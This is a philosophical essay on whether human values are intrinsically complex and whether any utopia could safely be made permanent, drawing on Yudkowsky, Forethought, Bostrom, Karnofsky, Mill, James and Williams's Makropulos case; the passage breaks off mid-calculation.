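# Are human values intrinsically complex, and could any utopia safely be made permanent?

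## What do "complex values" and "locking in a utopia" mean?

A utopia is an imagined or proposed society that its designers intend to be extremely good. Whether anyone could design one well enough to make it permanent depends on what people value for its own sake, and on how much of that a design can miss before the society stops being good.

Many people find it easier to describe a world they would reject forever than one they would accept forever, with no chance to revise it. They can describe a world to reject in one sentence, such as "Everyone is in severe pain and nobody can escape." Describing a world to accept takes much longer, because each description raises the question of what is missing from it. Some people draw a practical conclusion from this contrast, roughly as follows.

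1. When people inspect a proposed utopia closely, they find something in it that they would not accept forever.
2. The faults differ from one utopia to the next, so mending one design does not produce a recipe for the others.
3. The best explanation is that what people value has many parts, and that these parts interact.
4. So any design that someone made permanent now would probably omit something important.

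The argument depends mainly on inferring, from the different faults people find in utopias, that human values have many parts. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is weaker if other explanations are plausible. People may dislike the permanence of a utopia rather than its design, or they may be bad at picturing a very good life in enough detail to want it. The conclusion also assumes that omissions do serious harm, but a design that left out one good among fifty might still be worth keeping forever.

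In *Complexity of value*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, whose suggestions each have a different fault. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure center, and then a human being in a simulated world. The programmer now has to explain that beliefs should be true and friends should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Yudkowsky calls this "a very bad example" that may still convey an important intuition. That seems fair. He wrote both sides of the conversation, so it is no evidence that real attempts go this way, but it does make clear that "many parts" in the argument means facts about what someone wants that nobody could work out from the other facts.

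### Intrinsic value, monism and pluralism

Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Perhaps it is good because their needs are met, and perhaps that is good because it brings them pleasure. If we keep asking why, at some point we can only answer that the thing just is good, which means it has intrinsic value. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining the thing existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good.

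The distinction between instrumental and intrinsic goods affects what the designer of a utopia can leave out. The designer can drop an instrumental good once something else does its job or the job no longer needs doing. A society without disease, for example, can do without hospitals. But dropping an intrinsic good is a loss even if everything else goes well.

Monists hold that there is one basic intrinsic good, while pluralists hold that there are several, which don't reduce to each other or to some further good. The best-known monist view is hedonism, which holds that only pleasant experience is intrinsically good and only unpleasant experience is intrinsically bad. At the other extreme, the philosopher William Frankena drew up a long list of intrinsic goods in 1973. The list, which ends with "etc.", includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure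 and a good reputation.

Pluralists and monists disagree about whether there is more than one basic good. Almost everyone accepts that many different things are good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) makes clear. A hedonist, for example, can praise friendship and music and still hold that they matter only for the pleasure in them. A monist also has to show that the one basic good is not itself several goods. If "well-being" stands for health, pleasure and achievement together, then a theory that names well-being as the only good is not really monist.

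Yudkowsky checks whether one good reduces to another by asking what a very powerful agent would do if it cared only about the supposedly more basic one. For example, an agent with little power that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom, since freedom tends to make people a little happier. An agent with enormous power would have better options, and would set a very large number of brains to maximum happiness with no freedom at all. Anyone who thinks something is wrong with that outcome values something besides happiness. A convinced hedonist will say nothing is wrong with it, so the check can reveal what a person values but cannot refute hedonism.

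### Description length

In this debate, the "complexity" of a thing is its description length, which is the length of the shortest exact description of it in some fixed language, such as a programming language. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity. A million zeros have a tiny description length, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full record. Switching from one programming language to another changes the description length by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for everything described.

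Most long strings of symbols, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have such a description. Yudkowsky uses a calculation of this kind to argue that we should expect attempts to compress human values into a neat principle to fail. But the calculation applies to strings picked at random, and anyone who thinks the good is simple will deny that human values are much like a random string.

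Complexity of value is the thesis that no short rule captures what humans value for its own sake. Some rules look short only because they rely on what the listener already knows. "Make everyone happy" is three words long, but an exact description would have to include everything the listener knows about happiness. "Do whatever humans would want" is short because it leaves out what humans want, which someone would still have to find out from them. Yudkowsky rules this out by asking how much information an AI would need to do right without consulting humans any further.

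Finally, description length ignores computing time. Yudkowsky imagines a very small program that could find human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species like ours appeared. Human values would then have a short description in the strict mathematical sense, but nobody could use it, and running the program would mean creating and discarding a vast number of thinking species. Yudkowsky therefore counts only rules that someone could feasibly and acceptably put into practice. This weakens the thesis a little as mathematics, but a designer of utopias needs a usable rule anyway.

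The number of basic goods does not determine description length. A pluralist who recognized just two goods, both easy to define, would have a short rule, while a monist whose one good was "worthwhile happiness" might need a very long one. The philosopher Miles Tucker's point, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism*, is that a value can be analyzable even if it is irreducible. Spelling out the inner structure of such a value can take many pages. So settling whether pluralism or monism is true would not settle whether human values are complex.

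### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that "utopia is complicated" could mean any of the following:

- The rule for ranking worlds is long. This is complexity of value.
- The best world is intricate. This is complexity of outcome.
- Small errors are costly. This is fragility of value.
- Good worlds are rare among the likely ones.

A short rule can have an intricate outcome. In chess, the rules of movement and the aim of checkmating the opponent's king fit on a page or two, but the best play is very intricate. Similarly, a hedonist's short rule might require a future of enormous variety, if varied lives turned out to contain the most pleasure.

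The best world according to complex values can also be simple. A table that assigns scores to a million kinds of world, with no pattern in the numbers, has a huge description length, but its top score might go to an empty room. A less artificial case is a person who cares about a hundred different things, but about one simple thing far more than the rest. This person lives much like anyone else with modest resources, but if they had the resources of a galaxy, the best world by their standards might consist almost entirely of that one simple thing.

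"Intricate" needs some care here, because it cannot mean "having a large description length". If the rule is short, and so is the description of a finite set of possible worlds, then "the first world on the list with the top score" is a short and exact description of a best world. Writing K for description length and c for a small constant:

K(best world) ≤ K(rule) + K(set of possible worlds) + c

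Perfect chess therefore has a short description too, consisting of the rules and an instruction to search every line of play. It is intricate because getting from that description to the actual moves takes a lot of work, and because a person would need many different considerations to understand those moves. The inequality sets no lower limit, which is why the million-entry table can rank an empty room highest.

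When people reject a simple utopia as barren, they show a preference for intricate worlds, but a short rule that rewarded variety would produce the same preference. The better evidence that human values require a long rule is that failed utopias keep having different faults. Even that evidence is only as strong as the case that no single short principle explains all those faults.

How much value an error loses is a separate question from how complex the values are. Suppose a rule adds up a hundred unrelated goods, each with the same weight. The rule takes a long time to write down, but a design that misses one good still gets 99 percent of the value. A rule that multiplies the number of people by how well their lives go is very short, but a design based only on the number of people could end up with no value. The loss depends on how the parts combine. Yudkowsky's fragility thesis, that losing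 a small part of the specification can lose nearly all the value, is therefore a further claim that does not follow from complexity of value.

Rarity depends on which worlds are likely, and that depends partly on what people are trying to do. Almost every possible arrangement of the atoms in a city is rubble or gas, but cities still exist because people set out to build them. The research organization Forethought makes a version of the rarity claim that allows for this. It calls a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it has at least 90 percent of the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. It measures value by gambles, so that future X is twice as good as future Y if a fifty-fifty chance of X or extinction within a few hundred years is as good as Y for certain. Forethought argues that near-best futures on this scale are a very narrow target, which civilization is unlikely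 to hit unless some people work hard to find out what is best and then aim for it. Moral views differ on how narrow the target is, from easygoing views, on which many futures come close to the best feasible one, to fussy views, on which very few do.

Being near-best is also a different standard from the one in the opening exercise, because a society might achieve only half the value of the best feasible future and still be one its members would gladly accept forever.

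### Lock-in

To lock in a utopia is to fix its values or institutions so that later people cannot change them, or almost certainly will not. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) includes the second possibility because in some of the central cases, the people in power could change their minds and remake society but never do. It adds that with advanced enough technology, rulers might choose the preferences of each new generation. A dictatorship could then last without surveillance because everyone sincerely approved of it, so universal contentment in a permanent society is weak evidence that the society is good.

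A precise definition of lock-in is hard to find. Forethought prefers the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then and much less afterwards. This covers societies that keep changing within a narrow range, for instance through endless cycles of boom and bust. It also makes lock-in a matter of degree, since the definition doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable".

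Through lock-in, a society gives up option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. Until now, nobody has been able to give up much of it, because rulers die, they cannot settle the next generation's values, and their institutions drift from the founders' goals. Forethought argues that advanced AI and related technologies could remove these limits, perhaps within the lifetimes of people now alive.

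### Whose values?

In the argument about failed utopias, "what people value" could mean one person's values, the values most people share, or what is good regardless of what anyone thinks. The evidence bears on each differently.

If you reject a world after careful thought, that is more direct evidence about your own values than about anyone else's, although you might change your mind with more reflection. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can settle the complexity thesis without first saying what counts as getting values right. One candidate is reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their judgments and principles until the two fit together.

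Disagreement between people can look like complexity in their values. If every resident of a town had a short, clear idea of the perfect world, and no two ideas matched, every proposed utopia would meet the varied objections described in the argument, even though nobody in the town had complex values. The faults support complexity only if a single person keeps finding them in a utopia built to that person's own taste.

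If the question is what is objectively good, human reactions are evidence only so far as they track it. A hedonist can accept that people find fault with every utopia and still hold that some of those utopias would be excellent. What is good for someone may also differ from what is simply good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a healthy villain, whose health is good for the villain, though one might still think it bad that the villain is healthy. Similarly, a world could suit everyone in it and lack something that matters. Pluralists need not be relativists, since they can hold that there are several basic goods, all of them good whether or not a particular person or culture cares about them.

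## What happens when people try to design a utopia they would accept forever?

In this exercise, you may choose any world you can describe, but once you accept it, no one can revise it. Before accepting, you look for a complaint. If you find one, you add something to the world and look again.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds up a world in roughly this way in *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview about his book *Deep Utopia*. The blogger Scott Alexander reviews the book in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* and treats each addition as an answer to people with stricter standards for what counts as cheating. The version below draws on both.

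### Building a world one complaint at a time

One possible design is a world in which everyone feels intense pleasure all the time and nothing else happens. Bostrom warns against dismissing it too quickly. He thinks pleasure may be the most important single ingredient of a utopia, and that people who sneer at it might change their minds after sampling what advanced technology could provide. A hedonist could accept this design as it is, but many other people will object that the pleasure isn't about anything.

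A designer could remove the monotony by adding many different things to take pleasure in. Bostrom suggests beauty, truth and goodness. Alexander imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise that combines a parent's joy at the birth of a first child with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity, and then a different mixture in the afternoon. But everyone in this world may be alone, in which case anyone who feels loved is mistaken.

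The next thing to add is real relationships. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, wants the other people to be conscious, and says that talking to AIs with no inner experience would lose much of its meaning for him. Bostrom replies that people who got used to such companions might stop thinking about whether they were conscious. He may be right about how people would feel, but Greenberg's objection is that the companions would have no experience of their own. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for imagining a world worth living in, gives another reason to want real people. Other minds are among the most complicated things we deal with, so artificially perfect partners would make life simpler and poorer. But even real friends would have little to do for each other in this world, because machines do everything better.

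A designer might therefore add challenge. Bostrom compares the chores and needs of ordinary life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together, and asks what would give people shape if those chores and needs were gone. Games are one answer. They can stay challenging even when an easier method exists, because the goal can include limits on how it is reached. In golf, for example, carrying the ball to the hole doesn't count.

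Bostrom answers the complaint that golf is a made-up purpose by saying that people can give each other real ones. If Anna wants Ben to be satisfied, and Ben wants her to do something herself, then no machine can do it for her. He admits that the bare example is "a bit hokey", but some traditions already work this way, and so do wedding speeches, since a couple may feel let down if a machine wrote their friend's speech. Alexander finds the solution gimmicky and doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training plans exactly how much each would ever lift, a weightlifting contest would mostly show who had missed the fewest sessions. Bostrom suggests zones without rescue technology for climbers who want a real risk of death. Alexander asks what should happen if a climber lying in a crevasse there changes their mind and calls for help.

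In a world full of excellent challenges, somebody else might still have chosen them all, so the designer next adds freedom. Yudkowsky thinks people should make their own destinies under stable rules that are the same for everyone. But freedom can interfere with challenge. He argues that a shortcut makes a challenge feel less real even to people who refuse to take it, and that someone who constantly faces dangerous temptations can never safely have a moment of weakness. The designer therefore has to decide which freedoms to leave out, and each decision leads to a new complaint.

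If the designer gets this balance right but life then stays at the same level forever, Yudkowsky would complain that it lacks growth. He wants each person's life to keep getting better, in ways they look forward to but can't predict in detail. He also wants people to get smarter, fast enough to make sense of their old experiences but slowly enough to absorb the new intelligence. Growth makes it harder to accept one utopia forever, since people who keep growing may come to want a different world.

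The list may be incomplete. Yudkowsky gives 31 laws and closes by saying that he just happened not to write about humor. He also leaves the reader to find a world that satisfies all the laws at once. Bostrom expects that a society without urgent problems would discover "quiet values", such as honoring one's ancestors, which pressing needs now hide as the sun hides the stars. If he is right, nobody can finish the list while those needs remain.

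But the number of additions overstates the number of separate goods. Variety, challenge, growth and pleasant surprises all guard against boredom, so a monist could try to replace all four with a single requirement that life stay absorbing. That requirement doesn't cover the demand for real friends, because convincing imitations would be just as absorbing. Someone who still objects to both boredom and fake friends after careful thought probably values at least two things, but that is far short of 31.

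### Mill's question and James's week

John Stuart Mill recalls in his *Autobiography* (1873) that as a teenager he decided to be "a reformer of the world". He thought this made his happiness safe, because he could always make progress on reform and would never finish it. In the autumn of 1826, aged 20, he asked himself whether he would be very happy if all the reforms he hoped for happened immediately. He answered "No!" and sank into months of depression.

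Mill thought that the flaw in his life must be a flaw in life itself. He wondered whether, if the reformers succeeded and everyone were free and comfortable, pleasures would stop being pleasures because struggle and privation no longer sustained them. A similar complaint leads people to add challenge in the design exercise, but Mill did not settle on this view. In 1828 he read Wordsworth's poems and found in them a kind of joy that had "no connexion with struggle" and would be enriched by every improvement in human life.

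His "No!" is weak evidence that the reformed world lacked something. By his own account, he was already in a dull mood and ordinary pleasures seemed flat, so he might have given the same answer about almost any world. He also asked whether the reforms would make him happy, not whether they would be good. And he never stopped believing that happiness is the end of life, but he came to think that people find it only by aiming at something else, such as art or the good of others. So even if only one good matters, the way to achieve it may be indirect and complicated.

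William James, in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), describes a visit to Chautauqua, a lakeside summer assembly in New York State. It had a college, a chorus of seven hundred, every kind of sport and daily lectures, with no poverty, drunkenness or crime. James went for a day and was so enchanted that he stayed for a week. When he left, he was astonished to feel relieved. He found the order "too tame" and wanted the outside world back, with all its sins and sufferings. He concluded that Chautauqua lacked danger and struggle.

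James soon came to distrust this reaction. From the train to Buffalo he saw a workman on the edge of a very tall iron structure, and realized that he had been looking at life as "a remote spectator" who missed the heroism around him. He later granted that the people at Chautauqua surely had inner struggles that a visitor couldn't see. But he also denied that hardship is enough to make a life significant. Many laborers endured plenty of it, and he thought their lives were barren if they had no ideal to work for. He decided that a significant life combines some fresh ideal with courage and endurance.

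James was happy at Chautauqua and complained only after he had left, so his week there is better evidence of how a utopia looks from outside than of what Chautauqua lacked. His final answer is fairly short, but that doesn't make it a short rule for everything good, since significance might be only one of several goods, and James himself called the conclusion vague.

Mill and James also seem to want different worlds. Mill learned from Wordsworth that people can find lasting happiness in tranquil contemplation, which sounds like the calm that James was glad to escape. Mill persuaded his friend Roebuck to read the same poems, but Roebuck, who loved action and struggle, preferred Byron. No single way of life would have suited all three men, though each might have had fairly simple tastes.

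### Modern attempts

Yudkowsky calls his study of the subject Fun Theory. The first of his *31 Laws of Fun* is to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to the utopia for a while. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear "You'll never have to work again", but Yudkowsky suspects that life without work might not be so much fun two months later. The law seems like good advice for anyone designing a permanent world, because nearly all of that world's days come after people have adapted.

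In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky adds that a much better future ought to unsettle us. He thinks that if Benjamin Franklin arrived in the early twenty-first century, he would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky then tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. People there avoided giving away scientific discoveries, as we avoid giving away the ending of a film, so they got rid of textbooks and thought it unacceptable to talk about science in public. He had set out to shock himself, but ended up wondering whether getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea.

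Yudkowsky doesn't think that being shocking makes an idea right, and he says that very few discomforts come from things getting better. A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* objected that Franklin might be horrified because some things in the modern world are horrifying. But if Yudkowsky is even partly right, the argument from failed utopias is weaker, because people may be rejecting worlds they would love after a few years and accepting comfortable ones they would come to dislike.

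In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky collected descriptions of utopias, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate how appealing they were. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The highest-rated one let people do as they liked as long as they left others alone, and made everyone rich enough to afford whatever they wanted. This surprised him, because his respondents were overwhelmingly left-wing. His government-focused utopia did very badly.

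Single features did better than whole utopias. In Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia*, "no one goes hungry", no violent conflict and no discrimination by race or gender each averaged 4.5 or higher. One possible reason is that improvements clash when combined. Bostrom compares this to plastic surgery, where removing a wart helps but a long series of improvements can end in a face that looks wrong.

But Karnofsky's survey is only modest evidence for this. The three features all remove something bad, whereas a complete utopia also has to include some way of living. Averages can also hide disagreement, since every description would get a mediocre score if each person loved a different one.

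Karnofsky's own explanation is that utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, as George Orwell had already noticed. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living, and readers imagine everyone having to follow them. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, and so feel that something is missing from the utopia. His example is the novel *Walden Two*, in which members of a community work about four hours a day. Each sentence of a summary of the book sounded to him like an improvement, but the summary as a whole made him picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

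A utopia that promises only freedom avoids some of these problems but gives readers little to picture. Karnofsky therefore offers a range of worlds, from the present world without cancer, which is plainly better but not very inspiring, to one of constant pleasure. He hopes each reader can find a satisfying point in between. He blames the failures on the difficulty of describing utopias rather than on the idea of utopia.

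The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates concrete utopias, which people imagine as specific and human-scale, from sublime ones, which they describe as beyond our current understanding. A heaven where angels sing hymns and families reunite is concrete, while eternal union with God in perfect love is sublime. Carlsmith worries that concrete utopias are too small. He borrows a comparison from Bostrom, in which apes consider evolving into humans and look forward to having plenty of bananas. Sublime utopias avoid that mistake, but they can lose all content and appeal. Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments of one's life and imagining going much further in the same direction. Doing so may give people good reason for hope, but it gives a designer very little guidance about what to build. He also thinks that our failure to describe a perfect society is very little evidence about how good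 a society could be.

### Common-sense utopia

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" that avoids most of the complaints so far. A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they have many groups and cultures to choose from. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining replaces war, and nature recovers. Animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

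Common-sense utopia is probably the hardest of these worlds to refuse. It leaves room for friendship, challenge and growth without prescribing any of them, so people's lives there would vary and need not be very alien to us. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose might well think it close to the best possible future. Forethought calls that attitude "easygoing liberalism" and argues that common-sense utopia could still contain serious flaws that its residents would not notice.

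A utopia designed to last forever might be far too small. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Forethought puts the number of galaxies that civilization could affect at 20 billion. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, and one that stayed in the solar system would achieve far less. On critical-level views, though, lives below some positive level of wellbeing count against a population, so adding a vast number of mildly happy lives could make the future worse.

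Common-sense utopia might also treat digital beings badly without making them suffer. If people owned them as they now own software, they might be much worse off than they could have been, and owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their lives. But giving them full rights is also risky, because a fast-growing digital population could soon hold most of the votes. On views that give special importance to human values, the resulting society might lose nearly everything worthwhile.

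Another possible flaw is a mistake about wellbeing. Under hedonism, wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Other theories also count goods such as knowledge and friendship, or define wellbeing as getting what you want. Today these theories mostly support the same ways of helping people, because money, education and health are useful under all of them. Their implications would differ much more if technology became advanced enough to create beings who feel constant bliss but have no knowledge or friends. If hedonism is true, the varied lives in common-sense utopia may waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But if knowledge and friendship matter too, replacing those lives with blissful beings could lose almost everything of value.

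The last main example is space. During early settlement, people would claim essentially all the resources that civilization will ever have, so a mistake in dividing them could last. If each resource went to whoever got there first, a tiny number of people might end up with nearly everything. Equal shares might give large parts of space to people who had no use for them. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the cosmos as a nature preserve, while other people would see that as wasting most of its potential. Forethought lists further possible mistakes, such as too little diversity or a ban on the most valuable goods, and expects many more.

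These flaws support complexity of value less than you might expect from how many there are. Someone with a very short theory, such as that the best future is the one with the most pleasure, could criticize common-sense utopia for both its size and its use of resources. The list mainly shows that moral theories disagree about the future, and that Forethought is right to doubt that any option is safe according to all of them.

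Suppose that, on Forethought's scale, common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best feasible future. A near-best future has at least 90 percent of the best future's value, so a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would probably refuse this gamble. On Forethought's definition of value, anyone who still refuses after careful thought must believe that common-sense utopia has more than half the value of the best feasible future. Forethought accepts that its own view is not intuitively obvious, but argues that most plausible moral theories lead to it, partly because the value of a future may be the product of its components rather than their sum.

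### Other explanations for the failures

Complex values would explain why people keep finding faults in utopias, but so would weak imagination, the needs of storytelling, attachment to the familiar, or expectations that rise after each gain. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so it helps to compare their predictions.

If people find fault with utopias because human values are complex, then someone who had lived for years in a world that suited their tastes should still be able to name particular things it lacked, and no single principle should cover everything they named. Nobody has tested this, since all the modern evidence on this question comes from people reading or thinking about worlds they have never lived in.

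If people dislike utopias because they imagine them poorly, they should like a utopia more when they live in it than when they read about it. James was happy during his week at Chautauqua and complained after leaving, which fits this prediction, although one week is very short. More detail should also help readers picture a good world, but *Walden Two* sounded worse to Karnofsky as it became more specific. That is some evidence against poor imagination as the explanation, but reading a page of extra detail is still very different from living somewhere.

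Most well-known utopias come from fiction, so they may fail to appeal because of what stories require. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky observes that, according to writing guides, stories must contain conflict. If this is why utopias fail to appeal, people should find them dull to read about but not mind living in them, and plain descriptions should appeal more than novels. The highest-scoring utopia in Karnofsky's survey was a plain paragraph with no plot, but it still averaged below 4, so storytelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

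The needs of storytelling have probably influenced advice about designing utopias. *31 Laws of Fun* leaves open whether a real society should eliminate pain entirely, but says that a fictional story cannot. Some of Yudkowsky's laws may therefore be better evidence about what readers enjoy than about what makes a life good. Alexander wants to see a story set in Bostrom's utopia, to test whether outsiders would recognize the lives in it as happy and meaningful. But a very good life can be dull to read about, so a utopia could fail that test even if the people in it lived well.

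If people are attached to the familiar, they should miss whatever their own society provides, so people from different societies should miss different things. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a review of Bostrom's book, criticizes his concern with purpose on these grounds. According to the review, Bostrom asks his question about people much like himself, academics in rich Western societies, and mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. If people from those cultures did not miss purpose in a utopia, that would support this explanation.

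People who are attached to the familiar will probably also accept a large change more easily when it comes in small steps. Karnofsky suggests that someone who had lived through the last 300 years might feel fine about a present that would horrify someone brought straight here from 300 years ago. But gradual acceptance is hard to interpret, because the changes may have altered what the person values as well as what they are used to.

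Forethought suggests that expectations reset after each gain. People believe that some particular thing would make life nearly perfect, but when they get it, they decide that more has to go right than they had thought. Greenberg has heard of a tribe whose afterlife was like normal life except that the cows gave more milk, though he isn't certain it is true. Bostrom replies that people in that afterlife might dream of another one, with sweeter fruit and softer beds. If resetting explains the failures, we would expect people to keep complaining at much the same rate however good life gets, often to ask for more of the same thing, and to be unwilling to go back to how things were.

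New kinds of complaints would be better evidence for complex values. Bostrom mentions the Land of Cockayne, a legendary country of plenty, and says that endless food and rest would have been a fantasy for a medieval peasant. Many people now have full fridges and regular holidays, and some of them suffer from boredom and a lack of purpose. This complaint seems new, but it doesn't settle whether human values are complex, because the peasant may have valued purpose all along and been too hungry and tired to notice, or people may simply have found a new standard to fall short of.

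The complaint about fake friends is harder to explain in any of these other ways. Suppose your life continues exactly as it is now, except that machines have replaced your friends. The machines imitate them perfectly but feel nothing, and you will never find out. This life is familiar and easy to imagine. It has as much conflict as before, and no improvements for you to get used to. If you would still prefer the real friends, you probably value something besides how your life feels. That is a reason to doubt hedonism, but it doesn't show that human values are complex, because a list of two goods would still be short.

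## Is it the design people reject, or the eternity?

The complaints so far have been about what a utopia contains. But the exercise also requires people to accept a world forever, with no chance to revise it, and someone might refuse that even if they found no fault in the world itself. They might think any life would become tedious if it never ended, or they might dislike having no way out. They might also suspect that they are wrong about what they want and will find out too late.

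Not all of these reasons bear on whether values are complex. If every endless life becomes tedious, a hedonist, who values only pleasure, has as much reason to refuse one as anyone else. Someone who wants a way out for its own sake values freedom, but they may have few other values or many. Doubt about one's own values is more closely connected to complexity, since complex values are easier to get wrong. But a person torn between two very simple theories of the good would have the same doubt.

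Eternity can't be the whole explanation, because some people object to living in these utopias at all. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom says that you wouldn't want to live in most of the utopias people have come up with, because they seem too pat, or cloying, or like a plastic toy.

### The Makropulos case

The best-known argument that an endless life would become unbearable is "The Makropulos Case" (1973), by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The title comes from a Karel Čapek play about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. She is 342 and has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams concludes that immortality would be "intolerable" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*).

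Williams's argument starts from what gives anyone a reason to go on living. Many desires give no such reason. Even someone who wanted to die would prefer to have food and no toothache next week if they were going to be alive then. Williams calls such desires conditional, because they assume that you will be alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, doesn't assume this, so it can give you a reason to stay alive. Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, points out that categorical desires needn't be grand or form a conscious plan, and can include commonplace sources of happiness.

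Williams then presents a dilemma. If your character stays much the same, only certain kinds of things will ever seem worthwhile to you, and given enough time you will do them all often enough to lose interest. He thought this had happened to Elina. She could still prefer one dinner to another, but nothing gave her a reason to go on living.

If your character changes instead, new things can interest you, but the person enjoying them in ten thousand years may not be you. Even if it is you, Williams thinks you have no reason to want that life unless it is adequately related to your present aims. For example, you might not be glad to learn that you would survive as a contented person who cared about nothing you care about now.

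Behrendt finds another problem, which Williams mentions only briefly, for people whose characters stay fixed. If the world around Elina kept changing, she would have to become detached, so that events happened to her without really affecting her. Behrendt compares this to older people's complaints that neighborhood shops are closing and printed books are disappearing. Elina has used up what she cared about, but these people withdraw to protect what they still care about. Locking in a utopia would spare its residents much of this alienation by keeping things the same, but that would make boredom more likely.

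The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks Williams's deeper concern is with ordinary mortal life, where having a definite character is already in tension with staying engaged with the world. If so, eternity matters less to the argument than it seems to, and a utopia that lasted a few thousand years would have the same problem as an eternal one.

### Can a fixed character stay interested?

Most replies deny that someone with a fixed character must run out of interests. In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer separates pleasures that exhaust themselves from those that people can repeat. If you climb a mountain to prove to yourself that you can, you have no need to prove it again. Repeatable pleasures include food, music and sex. You may not want the same meal tomorrow, but you will probably want it again at some point. As the blog Against Professional Philosophy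 (2020) explains, Fischer thinks such pleasures could last forever if people spaced them out suitably. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) similarly objects that Williams assumes people need new experiences to avoid boredom.

Fischer's reply works well against the claim that an endless life must be intolerable, since one such life of well-spaced pleasures would refute it. But these pleasures may not give anyone a reason to live forever, because wanting good dinners might be only a conditional desire, like those Elina still had. Elina, however, no longer enjoyed anything, and plenty of people would gladly stay alive for another thousand years of good dinners with friends.

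Some categorical desires may also be inexhaustible. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and mentions that others have suggested love and friendship. In the comments on the forum post *Utopic Nightmares*, one person said that mathematics contains an infinite supply of problems. Another asked whether solving them would be any more exciting than finding the next digit of pi. The first replied that a fixed procedure gives every digit of pi, whereas some other sequences will always require new mathematics. That is a good answer about the supply of problems, but Williams's argument is about what people care about, and a particular person might stop caring about the problems before they run out.

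Forgetting might keep an endless life from becoming boring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a favorite symphony could sound completely fresh if you hadn't heard it for a hundred years. Your character could also stay fixed, because you can forget a symphony and remain much the same person. But if you had to forget most of your life every few centuries to keep it interesting, you would again face Williams's worry about whether the person who survives is you.

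Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish situational boredom (with particular things) from habitual boredom (with life in general). Williams's argument requires repetition to cause habitual boredom, and they argue that he hasn't shown it does. Psychological research gives them some support. According to In-Mind's *Bug or feature?*, students get bored when lessons are too easy or too hard and when they place little value on the material. You could repeat an activity many times without either being true. But much of this research comes from schools, and no one has lived long enough for researchers to study boredom over centuries.

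### Can a changing character still be you?

Other replies accept that people will change but deny that this would defeat the purpose of living longer. Behrendt notes that some critics think a person can survive more change than Williams allows. Most adults share few interests with their eight-year-old selves, yet an eight-year-old has good reason to want to grow up. Bayesian Investor expects to feel very differently about purpose after living for millions of years.

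Gradual change answers the worry about identity better than the worry about reasons. If you care about the person you will be in a century, and that person cares about their successor, and so on, everyone in the chain has a reason to go on to the next step. But you may have no reason to care about someone a million steps away. This is a problem for anyone who accepts a utopia forever, because they also accept it for later selves with different tastes. It would be a problem even if each self's tastes were very simple.

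The philosopher Gorman takes a position between Williams and his critics. A few people with an unusual psychology might be happy living forever, but it would be unreasonable for anyone to bet that they are one of them. Whether Gorman is right about the bet depends on the odds and the stakes. Suppose that a good year is worth 1, a year after life has become tedious is worth −b, and refusing the offer is worth 0. Let p be the probability that your life eventually becomes tedious. If you can't leave, the good years before the tedium hardly count in the long run, so the average expected value per year approaches:

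(1 − p) − pb

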